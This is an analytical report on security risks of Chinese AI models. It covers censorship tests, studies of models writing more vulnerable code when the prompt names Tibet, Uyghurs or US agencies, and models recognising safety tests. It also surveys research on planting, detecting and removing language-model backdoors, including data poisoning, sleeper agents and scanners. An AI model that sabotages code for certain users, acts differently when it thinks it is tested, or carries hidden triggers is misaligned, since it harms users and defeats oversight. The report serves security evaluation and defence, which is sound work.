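CAISI measures censorship by asking models questions on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official position and counting how many of the party's talking points each answer agrees with. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models did. In a later CAISI test with a larger set of questions, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

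The effect also appears in answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, from CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, reports that on politically sensitive topics in those countries, Kimi switched to the Chinese Communist Party's messages in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. A coding assistant's opinions on human rights may not matter much to a bank, but the bank has more reason to care if the training that produced them also affects the code.

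The American security company CrowdStrike tested for this in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases, web development and cryptography. They then varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that an application puts before each user's request. The plain version described a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a customer, a place or both, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The task stayed the same, so the addition should have made no difference to the security of the code.

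The researchers combined 121 versions of the system prompt with 50 tasks to make 6,050 different prompts. Models answer the same prompt differently each time, so CrowdStrike sent each one five times, collecting 30,250 answers per model. It ran the full DeepSeek-R1 from its downloaded weights, without the filters that DeepSeek's own service might add.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases when nothing was added to the prompt. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2 per cent. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". Both measures are correct, but a reader who sees only the relative one might think that half of the code was vulnerable. Given the 19 per cent baseline, most of the flawed answers would have occurred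 without any mention of Tibet.

The 8.2-point gap could be due to chance. Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent is 68 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in a hundred. That would be reasonable evidence from a single comparison planned in advance. But with 121 versions, chance would be expected to produce three or four such gaps, in one direction or the other, even if the added words had no effect.

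CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, each led to significantly less secure code. This pattern is more persuasive than the Tibet figure alone. But CrowdStrike does not publish the statistical test or the full results. Its lists of customers and places would make 225 combinations, and its post does not explain why the company chose 121.

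An AI model scored each answer for vulnerability from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the model, a human analyst at CrowdStrike scored 85 randomly chosen answers by the same rules. The model correctly classified the code as vulnerable or not in 91 per cent of them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that were vulnerable with the share of vulnerable answers that were flagged, was 0.89.

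If the judge's 9 per cent error rate applied equally to both groups, it would make the real gap look smaller. For example, if the judge wrongly failed 9 per cent of the secure code and wrongly passed 9 per cent of the flawed code, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.2. The greater danger is that the judge marks one group more strictly, perhaps because the code itself mentions Tibet. The check covered only 85 answers from a large experiment, which is too few to rule that out.

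In one CrowdStrike example, R1 wrote payment-processing code for a bank in Tibet. It put secret values directly into the program, handled customers' data insecurely and produced invalid code, yet the accompanying text described the code as following PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up, R1 repeatedly built a website for a Uyghur community group, and every version had severe flaws. The version that CrowdStrike describes in detail had a working administrators' page that anybody could open. A website for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

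R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. In some of these, the model wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then answered with a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike had put no filter around the model, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow behaviour changes its behaviour in unrelated areas. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". R1 may have learned to respond badly when the names of Falun Gong or the Uyghurs appear while it was learning to treat these groups as bad. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to settle the question, and its experiment could not have distinguished an accident from a deliberate choice.

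CrowdStrike also found the bias in a smaller version of R1, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and reported that it was often more extreme there than in the full R1. A bill of materials that recorded only the origin of the starting weights would have listed the smaller model as American.

### A replication that found nothing

Kroiz and Singh's *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes several failed attempts to reproduce CrowdStrike's result. The closest to the original used two of CrowdStrike's most prominent triggers and a control, with five runs of each of 20 tasks, or 100 answers per condition. An AI judge scored the code from 1 to 5, as in CrowdStrike's study, and the researchers saw no noticeable difference between conditions. They again saw none with a simpler judge that answered a specific yes-or-no question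 about each task, such as whether an attacker could slip commands into a database query.

They also ran the two triggers and the control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a test set from Meta and CrowdStrike that checks code with fixed rules instead of an AI judge. Again they found no noticeable difference. They then tested whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general. R1 solved the problems normally, even when the prompt was strongly hostile to the Chinese government. In one set of tasks, it began refusing only when they described the customer as affiliated with a Falun Gong terrorist group.

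The replication is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike's finding than it first appears. With 100 answers per condition, a test at the usual significance level would miss a real rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent about seven times in ten. The high baseline is a more serious problem. In the first attempt, the judge rated 85 per cent of R1's code as vulnerable even without a trigger. The rate could therefore rise by at most 15 percentage points, which made it impossible to find a relative increase of 43 per cent, the equivalent of a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent.

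Kroiz and Singh could not say whether the tasks were too hard, the judge's instructions were poor or something else was wrong. A commenter who read the answers agreed with the judge that the code was insecure. Kroiz and Singh say they have no background in security and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design, so their failure to reproduce its result may come from their own approach. Two teams measured the same model and got baselines of 19 and 85 per cent, so the choice of tasks and marking scheme evidently matters far more than any mention of Tibet. The 282-sample test avoids the AI judge and is the best evidence against a large effect, but it too would miss a rise of CrowdStrike's size about a third of the time.

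### Booz Allen's personas

Booz Allen Hamilton, a large American government contractor, ran a broader study in May 2026. Its report, *What's in America's Code?*, compares four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The main finding is that Chinese models write more vulnerable code when the user appears to work for the US government.

The researchers told a model who was asking in two ways. The first was a short phrase added to the system prompt, as CrowdStrike had done. The 27 versions included American agencies and companies, Chinese ones, politically sensitive groups, and neutral controls such as a local restaurant. The second was a persona, a backstory of several sentences, such as one in which the model was a senior engineer at an American defence contractor working on classified systems. Across eight tasks, the models wrote new programs, added features to existing ones or looked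 for ten flaws that the researchers had planted in a small application.

The personas have a problem as an experiment. The American one also tells the model to meet named security standards and to take pride in secure code, whereas the neutral one gives no advice about security. A comparison between them changes the customer and the instructions at the same time. The headline figures seem to avoid this, because Booz Allen's technical appendix describes them as a comparison between the plain baseline and the short phrase for a US federal agency:

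| Model | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% |

The appendix reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code, counting DeepSeek's 5 per cent increase. Neither document gives a margin of error for any of the changes. The appendix counts 3,389 runs, while the main report says "more than 2,800". Booz Allen scored only 1,016 runs for vulnerabilities, which it attributes to refusals. That is about 200 per model, or seven or eight for each phrase if they were evenly spread. With so few answers, a 5 per cent change could easily be due to chance. MiniMax's 20 per cent change is barely larger than Claude's in the other direction, so only Qwen3-Coder's result is large enough to be much evidence on its own.

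Refusals can also distort the scores. If a model refuses the harder tasks under one phrase but not another, the remaining answers come from different mixes of tasks.

Even the Qwen result doesn't show whether the model was responding to the American government in particular or to governments in general. A program for any government agency may be longer or more complicated than one for an unnamed customer, and so contain more flaws. The obvious check is to compare the results for a Chinese government agency, which was among the 27 versions, but its vulnerability scores weren't published.

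The refusal tests had better controls. Researchers asked the models to build tools for American agencies dealing with China, then repeated most of the tasks with Russia in place of China. According to the appendix, every Chinese model accepted the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases". This can't be right as written, because the refusal rates in its own chart never exceed 80 per cent. The models may still refuse selectively, and a customer can at least see a refusal when it happens.

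Both documents say Booz Allen saw no model insert a backdoor, and the main report adds that there is no proof anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. Yet the same report calls the vulnerabilities "highly obfuscated" and says ordinary tools can't catch "this level of tradecraft". Those words suggest a skilled saboteur, but the tests provide no evidence of one. The appendix says the flaws passed standard code review and security scanners but failed under security testing. That would matter to a buyer who relies on scanners, though ordinary mistakes by a competent model could fit the same description.

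CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both sell security services. Booz Allen's report advertises the company's ability to test foreign models and calls for a ban on Chinese ones in government work and critical infrastructure. The measurements may still be accurate, but this commercial interest makes independent checking more important, and outsiders need the missing error margins and unpublished comparisons to check the conclusions.

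A third company has since found a similar effect in Qwen3-Coder with a better comparison. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that applications the model wrote for a US defence contractor were 19 per cent more likely to be hackable than those it wrote for a Chinese defence contractor. *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026) gives the absolute rates as 70 and 59 per cent. Because both customers are defence contractors, the kind of work can't explain the difference.

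Luria's firm, Hirundo, says the gap disappeared after it retrained the model to remove its alignment with the party. This would fit CrowdStrike's suggestion that political training is the cause, but retraining can change other things, and Hirundo is promoting the retrained model. Adding an instruction to write secure code did not remove the bias, and the American contractor's applications were still 27 per cent more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's.

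### What an average can tell a buyer

All of these studies measure average behaviour. CrowdStrike says R1 won't write insecure code every time a trigger appears, so a programmer who gets one flawed answer can't tell whether the customer's name contributed to the flaw. Detecting a difference requires comparing many answers with and without the name.

The number of answers needed grows quickly as the difference gets smaller. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent, a tester needs about 410 independent answers in each group. For a relative rise of 5 per cent, from 19 to 19.95 per cent, the tester needs about 27,000. Booz Allen's scores aren't simple rates, so these figures don't apply to them exactly, but they show roughly how little a tester can learn about a 5 per cent change from a few answers. A tester also learns less from five runs of the same task than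 from five different tasks. Booz Allen's appendix makes a related criticism of company buyers, saying they usually run each test prompt once.

A buyer also has to compare these effects with the general quality of AI-written code. Veracode (2026), another security vendor, found that the best of 11 models, GPT-5.5, passed 68 per cent of its security tests. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max came last at 50 per cent, but six of the models scored between 50 and 53, and the Chinese models Kimi-K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5 beat several Western ones. A company that accepted code from any of these models without checking it would take a much larger risk than the 8.2-point effect that CrowdStrike measured. For most buyers, the sensible response to both problems begins with testing the finished code for security flaws, whoever made the model.

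Test results also apply only to the model tested. Cursor's Composer 2 was built from Kimi K2.5, which did best among the Chinese models in Booz Allen's study, but Cursor's training could have improved or worsened Composer 2's security. Cursor's customers would need tests of Composer 2 itself, with the system prompt and tools they will use. CrowdStrike similarly advises testing an assistant in its intended setting.

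Testers in these studies could find the biases because they could guess which words might matter. Tibet and Taiwan are obvious topics to try on a Chinese model. Testers would have no similar way to guess a phrase that someone had chosen in secret.

### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural testing also relies on a model behaving the same way in the test as in use. This assumption is weaker if the model can distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Clues might include an implausible company name, a mailbox with only six emails or a dilemma that seems contrived. If the model then behaves more carefully than usual, the test will understate the risk. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a model can learn during training to behave better in response to certain kinds of text.

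Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising a safety test to recognising it nearly as often as American models, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*. Neo Research, a Singapore firm, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu using Anthropic's fictional scenarios, which threaten a model's goals or continued operation. Anthropic's own Claude 4.5 Opus scored close to 80 per cent on recognising the tests. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

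A model's recognition that it is being tested doesn't prove that it is behaving differently. An audit of Kimi K3 by Anzen Research found that the model almost always recognised that it was under evaluation, including when it did nothing wrong. To learn whether recognition changes behaviour, testers have to compare the model's answers when it suspected a test with its answers to similar tasks when it did not. When a model recognises nearly every test, there are almost no answers of the second kind to compare.

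Testers can also look for signs of trouble in the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Booz Allen's appendix calls this reasoning the most important evidence for catching a model that appears helpful while producing worse code. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 quoted a rule against military work in its reasoning, then wrote the code anyway. The code tried to load six software packages that don't exist. Anyone who had read the reasoning would have known to check that answer more carefully. But a model might reach the same decision without writing it down, leaving only its code as evidence.

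This problem affects comparisons like CrowdStrike's less than it affects a single pass rate. If R1 recognises a test equally often with and without the word "Tibet", both groups of prompts are affected and much of the difference between them may remain. Long personas are riskier because a detailed story about classified work may itself make the model more likely to recognise a test, which adds another difference between the groups. The House Homeland Security Committee warned in November 2026 that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, but an American model that recognises tests creates the same difficulty.

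Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by using a customer's real files and requests instead of invented ones. They can also keep checking samples of the model's work after the customer has started using it. The most dangerous actions are the hardest to test realistically. A bank would not want to give an untrusted assistant the real passwords to its payment system for a test, so the tester has to build an imitation, which the model may recognise.

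## Experiments that plant hidden behaviour in language models

Since outsiders can't guess a secret trigger, researchers have planted backdoors in their own models. Because they know what they hid, they can measure how hard it was to plant, how often a given detection method finds it, and whether later training removes it.

### What the 2022 proof covers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate, and the bank finds nothing wrong when it checks the model on a sample of past applications. But the firm has kept a secret key. The firm can use this key to work out a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that makes the model approve it.

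The paper calls such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one meaningfully better than by guessing. "Efficient" rules out searches whose running time becomes impractical as the model grows. The definition has two versions. In the black-box version, the bank can only send inputs to the model and read the answers. In the white-box version, it has the complete model, including the weights, and the training data.

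The black-box result applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The altered model's answer differs from the original's only when the input contains a valid digital signature, hidden in the tiny change. To find even one such input, the bank would have to forge a signature, which the proof assumes is infeasible, as much of internet security does. Even someone who had seen many doctored applications couldn't produce a new one.

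The white-box result is much stronger but covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. Both start from random numbers. The dishonest firm runs the agreed training on the agreed data but chooses starting numbers that only look random. To notice this, the bank would have to solve a problem that computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can solve. For random Fourier features, the problem involves lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and for the networks it is finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

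A customer of an online coding assistant has black-box access to the model, while a firm that has downloaded Kimi K2.5 has white-box access. The white-box proof doesn't cover models like Kimi K2.5, so Goldwasser and colleagues' summary, that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", is broader than their white-box theorems. Their work does rule out a detector that is guaranteed to work on every kind of model, but detection might still work on the language models that people use.

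Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on attackers who poison training data, which means adding or altering examples to teach a model a hidden rule. If an attacker can teach a model to recognise triggers from 10,000 inputs, each labelled as a trigger or not, anyone else can use the same training to learn the rule from 10,000 such examples. A rule too hard for a defender to learn is therefore also too hard to plant in this way. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

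This is of limited use to a buyer, because the defender needs about as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and a buyer who merely suspects a supplier has no triggers to learn from. The proof also excludes attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the randomness of training. A developer that trains its own model can do either, unlike an outsider who slips text into someone else's training data.

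### Sleeper agents and 250 documents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor from a language model. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and flawed code when it gave another, and others to answer a particular cue with a hostile sentence. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer but still had the backdoor.

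Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training themselves, as a dishonest supplier would. An outsider can usually only put documents on the public web and hope that a developer collects them. Researchers had assumed that such an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which trained it to produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size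 with 250 documents, but not with 100, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-weight model's training text.

The same pattern held when the researchers fine-tuned an existing Llama model to stop refusing requests after a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 harmless training examples as with 1,000.

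Producing gibberish is about the simplest hidden behaviour possible, and the study leaves open whether one more useful to an attacker, such as harmful action by an agent in a particular setting, would need more documents. The study also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Fedasiuk uses the 250-document result to argue for caution about Chinese models, but it applies equally to any developer that trains on the open web. A dishonest supplier gains little from needing so few documents, because it can poison as much of its own data as it likes. The result matters more for honest suppliers, American or Chinese, whose models a third party could compromise without their knowledge.

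### When clean data makes the backdoor stronger

A developer might train a small test model on each new dataset and reject any that produces odd behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a way for poisoned data to pass such a check.

Researchers instructed the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German words, for users with a particular first name. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the lists with 100,000 others that the original model had produced for other users. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never when it didn't. Longer training on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect, and using 20 times as many lists for users with that name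 produced German in at most 4 per cent of answers.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provide a contrast. If every example contains both the name and the number task, the data doesn't show which of them goes with German, and training tends to link German to the task. Adding examples of the task without the name means training can link German to the name. This may also explain why clean data seemed to matter so little in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, whose training sets always included plenty of examples without the trigger.

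The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading when instructed to do so. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent, but left the rate under a normal instruction unchanged. The language models had only 4 or 8 billion weights, and the effect needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. Clean data was also not always necessary, since the smaller model learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned examples alone. Even so, the result weakens any assurance case that relies on inspecting each dataset separately.

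### What the scanners find

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community. From 2020, competing teams built detectors, and evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast but becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing but did better on larger models.

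In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly. But the organisers had admitted only backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When they later ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was no better than guessing. A backdoor that works a third of the time could still suit an attacker who can try repeatedly. In an earlier round, however, on models that answer questions about a text, making the backdoors less reliable barely affected most detectors.

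TrojAI's detectors also raised false alarms because clean models learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can sometimes exploit a shortcut as if someone had planted it. Reese and colleagues call these exploitable shortcuts "natural" trojans. They are real vulnerabilities, but a buyer who took one as proof of sabotage would wrongly accuse the supplier.

The TrojAI report, dated 23 January 2026, concluded that large language models have so many possible inputs that traditional detection methods are obsolete. Twelve days later, Microsoft announced a scanner that avoids searching through all of them. It uses a finding by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well and can be induced to repeat them. The scanner collects this leaked text, picks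 out recurring fragments, and checks whether any of them causes a characteristic change in the model's internal activity and output. The user needs the model's weights but does not have to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

The team tested the scanner on 41 models that gave a fixed reply to a fixed trigger, and it found the backdoor in 36 (88 per cent). It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when triggered, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did better than two other scanners, one of which found no more than two-thirds of the backdoors in any family of models, even when the researchers gave it a description of the hidden behaviour.

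Thirteen clean models are too few to show that a scanner rarely raises false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in eighteen. Even a 1 per cent rate would produce some 1,700 false alarms across the 170,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face. A buyer checking one model can investigate a single alarm, but a hosting site would need a much better estimate of the false-alarm rate before scanning every model.

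The detection rate also comes from tests on backdoors of a familiar kind. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 45 of the 47 themselves, and the other two were public copies of the *Sleeper Agents* design. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the scanner could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, and that they mostly did not test triggers that depend on context. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several. The largest model they tested had 14 billion weights, and Kimi K2.5 has about 74 times as many.

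A trigger may also be a meaning, such as any sign that the user works in a certain industry, so a scanner has no fixed wording to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers when they already knew the hidden behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports partial success on two backdoored models that other researchers had released. The method produced prompts close in theme to the triggers. None set off the backdoor, but they might still help a human investigator.

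Another approach is to detect the hidden behaviour when it is triggered, using a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes have separated normal from triggered behaviour almost perfectly in models of the *Sleeper Agents* type, including probes trained without the trigger. Reese and colleagues had less consistent results, even though they gave their probes examples of the triggers. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, their probes averaged 0.998 when the hidden reply came straight after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. Only someone who runs the weights can use a probe, so a firm that hosts Kimi K2.5 can use one but its customers cannot.

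### Whether a backdoor survives the buyer's own training

American companies often retrain a Chinese model before selling it, and they might hope that this removes any hidden behaviour. The evidence on whether it does is mixed, partly because "training" covers very different procedures.

When Souly and colleagues continued training a backdoored model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, but they had too few cases to explain why. The *Sleeper Agents* backdoors, by contrast, could survive both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning meant to make the model safe. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoors can be built to withstand further training completely, but left open whether their white-box backdoors can be too.

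Training designed to remove backdoors removes them better than general safety training does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a method that improved removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger. But Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem, because a defender who has reduced a backdoor's effect can't be certain that the backdoor is gone.

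A more drastic option is to use the Chinese model only as a teacher and train a different model on its answers. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the American company CTGT did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that the new model did not inherit the original's censorship. This is limited evidence about backdoors, because CTGT tested only for censorship, in one pair of models with 152 pairs of questions. By contrast, CrowdStrike reported that the politically linked flaws it found in DeepSeek's code output also appeared in a Llama model trained on DeepSeek's answers.

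Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 on a large amount of code and then used reinforcement learning. The training on code might have weakened a backdoor, as clean training did for Souly and colleagues, but the *Sleeper Agents* results suggest that one could survive the reinforcement learning. Cursor has published no measurement of what would survive. It could plant a harmless backdoor in its own copy of the base model, repeat the training and check whether the backdoor still worked. That would be expensive for a model with a trillion weights, and the result might not hold for a backdoor designed to last.

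### What 30,250 clean answers would prove

Suppose a buyer with no scanner tests a coding assistant by collecting 30,250 answers from it, as many as CrowdStrike collected from each model it studied. The buyer draws the tasks at random from its own work and finds no sabotage in any of the answers.

If the true rate of sabotage on such tasks were p, the chance of seeing none in 30,250 independent trials would be (1 − p)^30,250. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.000099. The buyer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. (A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials.)

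The bound assumes that the trials are independent. CrowdStrike's total came from running 6,050 prompts five times each. If a model always behaved the same way on the same prompt, the repeats would add no information, and the bound would weaken to about 1 in 2,000.

In both cases, as in the earlier example of 3,000 clean tasks, the bound applies only to inputs like those sampled. It does not limit how often the assistant fails when an attacker who knows the trigger chooses the input.

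More testing doesn't solve this problem. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10^23 possibilities. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take roughly ten billion years. Real backdoors can be easier to set off, because they often respond to approximate triggers. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, a single fragment of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But an attacker can train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, so a buyer can't count on approximate ones working.

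### How likely a planted backdoor is

Nobody has publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026) repeats this from Viola Zhou's August reporting at Rest of World. A week earlier, Albergotti wrote that officials' fear of backdoors "has never been established with any solid evidence". The security firm HiddenLayer analysed DeepSeek-R1 in depth and found no country-specific backdoor, according to Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*

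The lack of a published backdoor in a model should reassure a buyer more if investigators were likely to have found one. A buyer might, purely for illustration, start by giving a model a 5 per cent chance of containing a backdoor. If investigators had an 80 per cent chance of finding and publishing such a backdoor by now, the lack of a published finding should lower the estimate to about 1 per cent. If they had only a 10 per cent chance, the estimate should fall only to about 4.5 per cent.

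The second case is closer to the present situation. The scanners with published results have been tested on much smaller models and simpler backdoors, and CAISI's public evaluations of Chinese models include no reported search for backdoors. A government that found one might keep it secret, to avoid revealing its search methods or to use the backdoor itself. The lack of reported backdoors is also weak evidence that American models have none, because outsiders mostly can't examine their weights.

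Some experts doubt that such a backdoor would work well enough to be useful. Jason Corso, an AI professor at the University of Michigan, told Nikkei Asia in an article republished by KrASIA that planting one is "theoretically possible" but that current models do not reliably retain the necessary triggers. The laboratory backdoors described here were often very reliable, but most did something simple, such as repeating a sentence or switching language. Corso's doubt is more plausible for a backdoor that must carry out a complicated task in an unfamiliar computer system, years later and after several companies have retrained the model.

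A backdoor is attractive to a state because it could cost little and reach many users. China's intelligence law lets the government demand a developer's help. The developer already controls the training, and American companies then distribute the weights, sometimes under another name. A backdoor that inserted ordinary-looking security flaws into code would also be easy to deny, because models often write flawed code anyway. Fedasiuk adds that no certification can guarantee that even a medium-sized model is free of backdoors, so a state could reasonably expect to escape detection for some time.

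A state that hid a trigger in a model with published weights would be giving its adversaries evidence. The developer can't recall the weights once it publishes them, and investigators can re-examine the same file for years with better tools. Every customer receives that file, including Chinese companies and agencies, so anyone who discovered the trigger could use it against them too. The attacker also needs a way to send the trigger to the right copy, and that copy must have access to something worth attacking. A dishonest supplier could target one customer much more easily through its online service, where it could change the model for that customer alone and change it back afterwards.

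One proven backdoor could also drive away foreign users of China's open models, and China appears to value the influence that those users give it. President Xi Jinping publicly reaffirmed the country's commitment to open-source AI in July 2026. A lawyer quoted in the Nikkei article argues that foreign dependence on these models could itself become a "chokehold", comparable to China's position in rare earths. A state that wants to get into an ordinary company also has easier methods, because outsiders can already hijack models that nobody has sabotaged.

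For these reasons, a backdoor is unlikely to be the main danger for a bank or a delivery company that uses a Chinese model. They apply less to a defence ministry or a power grid operator. In a crisis, a state might risk exposure to use a backdoor once against such a target, and it could choose a trigger that would never appear anywhere else.

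## China's accusation that Nvidia chips contain a backdoor

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train and run large AI models. According to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), Nvidia designed the H20 specifically for China to comply with American export restrictions. The US government had let Nvidia resume H20 sales in China only about two weeks before the summons, CTV News reports.

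### The regulator's grounds and Nvidia's denial

In a statement quoted by TRT World, the CAC gave two grounds: American lawmakers had called for tracking and location functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia already had "mature" technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. The regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* points out that Chinese law does not usually treat such a summons as a penalty.

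The statement contained no technical evidence, such as a record of an H20 contacting an outside server or a piece of its firmware (the software built into a device) that could disable it. The lawmakers' proposal was not yet law, so it was not evidence of what was already in the chips. The claim about the experts is more specific and may come from a Reuters report earlier that year. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips, told Reuters that Nvidia's products already contained much of the technology for tracking, and independent experts agreed. That could mean only that the chips had the necessary parts, such as an identity key, and not that they were sending data to anyone. Foster also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but he was describing rules he hoped regulators would write.

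Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". Like any statement from a distrusted supplier, the denial needed independent evidence. Some Chinese commentators treated the matter as open. CTILS's *Experts* (2025) quotes Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee of China's industry ministry, on what would follow "if" the chips had backdoor risks.

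A Chinese data centre could investigate part of the accusation on its own. An H20 has no radio, so it can report its location or receive a command only through the server's network connection, which the operator can record or block. A lack of suspicious traffic is much weaker evidence against a shutdown function than against location tracking, because a dormant function sends nothing and a chip designed to stop on a certain date would not need to receive a message.

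### The Chip Security Act

The CAC's first ground concerned the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the House in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated two weeks before the summons, lists several acceptable ways to verify where chips are. An exporter could have someone inspect the chips at the customer's site, or an American-headquartered company that controlled the chips could certify that none was missing. A third option was "ping-based location verification", in which a chip answers a signal from a trusted server.

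The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) describes audits, legal statements and location trackers as possible ways to comply, so the bill would not necessarily require adding anything to a chip. The office expected the Commerce Department to need only ten more staff.

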